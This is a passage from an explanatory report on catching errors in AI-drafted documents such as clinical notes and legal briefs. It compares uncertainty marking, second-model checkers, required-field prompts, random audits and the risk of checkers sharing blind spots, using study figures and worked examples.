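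Another approach is to mark the passages that a model is unsure about and have a person review only those. In an invented example that favors this method, the marked passages make up 10% of a document and contain 70% of its errors, and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in them. The reviewer then finds 63% of all the errors, slightly more than someone who reads everything and catches 60%, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

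The errors that uncertainty marks miss are likely to be the worst ones. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that scores based on consistency are lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time. Users may also assume that someone has checked the unmarked text. In the large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations between statements led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. On this evidence, uncertainty marks can help an organisation decide what reviewers should read first, but it shouldn't let them skip text because it is unmarked.

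### A second model as checker

A second model never gets tired, and it can read the whole source every time. How well it works depends on the material.

| What the model checked | Errors caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in excerpts from legal briefs | 84% | About 59% of its flags | Liu and colleagues |
| Published AI research papers | 60% of 90 planted errors | 17% of its flags | *To Err Is Human* |
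| Clinical notes with a missing fact, one prompt | 37% of notes | 6% of clean notes | Fox and colleagues |
| The same notes, one check per fact | 25% of notes | 3% of clean notes | Fox and colleagues |
| A table of facts from ten documents | 2 of 61 wrong entries | Not measured | *Expediting data extraction* |

The first row comes from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which planted errors in 1,300 excerpts and tested five models. GPT-5 did best, taking about 15 steps per excerpt. Its false-alarm figure is approximate because it is calculated from a score that combines errors caught with flags that were right. The second row comes from *To Err Is Human* (2025), which measured false alarms on separate papers. In 60 of those papers, the checker reported 316 mistakes, and people confirmed 263.

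These checkers are useful for finding possible errors, but none is good enough to approve a document. In the legal test, a lawyer would have to check about five flags to find two real errors. That effort is well worth it before a court filing but may not be for an internal memo.

Omissions remain the weak point. Fox and colleagues tried changing the wording of the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically, but these mostly changed how readily the model flagged notes. Only checking the note fact by fact, as described earlier, made the model better at telling flawed notes from complete ones. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a similar approach to witness testimony, using a tool that shows lawyers possible omissions and unsupported claims.

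Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, close to the rate in the census. The more sensitive of the two methods would flag 55 of these and 53 of the complete notes, so about half its flags would be right, and it would miss the other 95 omissions. The real figures would differ, because Fox and colleagues found that the settings from their test did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The other method catches fewer omissions, but each flag shows the missing fact, so a doctor can deal with it in seconds.

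### Required fields and random audits

Experts advise clinics to use prompts that make the doctor confirm medications, dosages and allergies, according to Healthcare Dive. The advice is sensible because errors in those fields can do serious harm and a specific question is easier to answer than a general one. But it is not a tested result, and Beck's experiment shows how such a prompt could backfire.

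Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the others and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy was still higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. For drug doses, that result is worse despite the higher accuracy, since a missed error does far more harm than a needless check. The problem was that rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it. A prompt that makes the doctor type every dose before seeing the one in the draft would remove that difference. It would also take longer, and someone should test it on planted errors before a hospital makes it compulsory.

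Random audits prevent few errors directly. If a clinic audits 5% of its notes and corrects everything it finds, at least 95% of the errors remain. Audits are valuable because they can reveal that one template keeps producing wrong dates or that an update has made the product worse. Atiku reports that NHS testers in the south-west of England found scribes' accuracy changed as suppliers updated them, so a detection rate or error rate measured last year may no longer hold.

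Audits might also keep reviewers alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people were more careful after a visible failure, and telling doctors at once that they missed a planted error might have the same effect. But the extra care had nearly disappeared after one correct task, so a quarterly report on audit results would probably do little to keep reviewers attentive.

### When the checker shares the drafter's blind spots

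A second check helps most when it misses different errors from the first. Several checks look independent but aren't, including the earlier examples of a checker who sees only a faulty transcript and an officer who already expects what a chatbot falsely claims.

Having the same model review its work in a new session makes little difference. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models caught 50% of factual errors when reviewing in the session that produced the work and 48% in a new one, and the difference was under six points for every kind of error. A second review in the same session did no better. Switching to another company's model may help with some errors, but nearly all of the models that Fox and colleagues tried performed close to chance at detecting omissions.

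Shared blind spots are dangerous because two checkers who find mostly the same errors appear to have found nearly all of them. Suppose a document has 50 errors and each checker finds 30. If they work independently, they will have 18 errors in common and find 42 between them. If they share most of their blind spots, they might have 27 in common and find only 33.

A manager who doesn't know the true number of errors can estimate it by multiplying the two checkers' counts and dividing by the number of errors both found. For the independent checkers, this gives 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50, which is correct. For the checkers with shared blind spots, it gives 30 × 30 ÷ 27, or about 33, which is the number they already found. The manager would conclude that they had found every error when they had missed 17.

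An organisation can test whether two checkers share blind spots by planting errors, because it then knows how many there are to find. The test measures how many of the errors missed by the first checker are found by the second. In this example, the first checker misses 20 errors. An independent second checker finds 12 of them, while one who shares the first checker's blind spots finds three.
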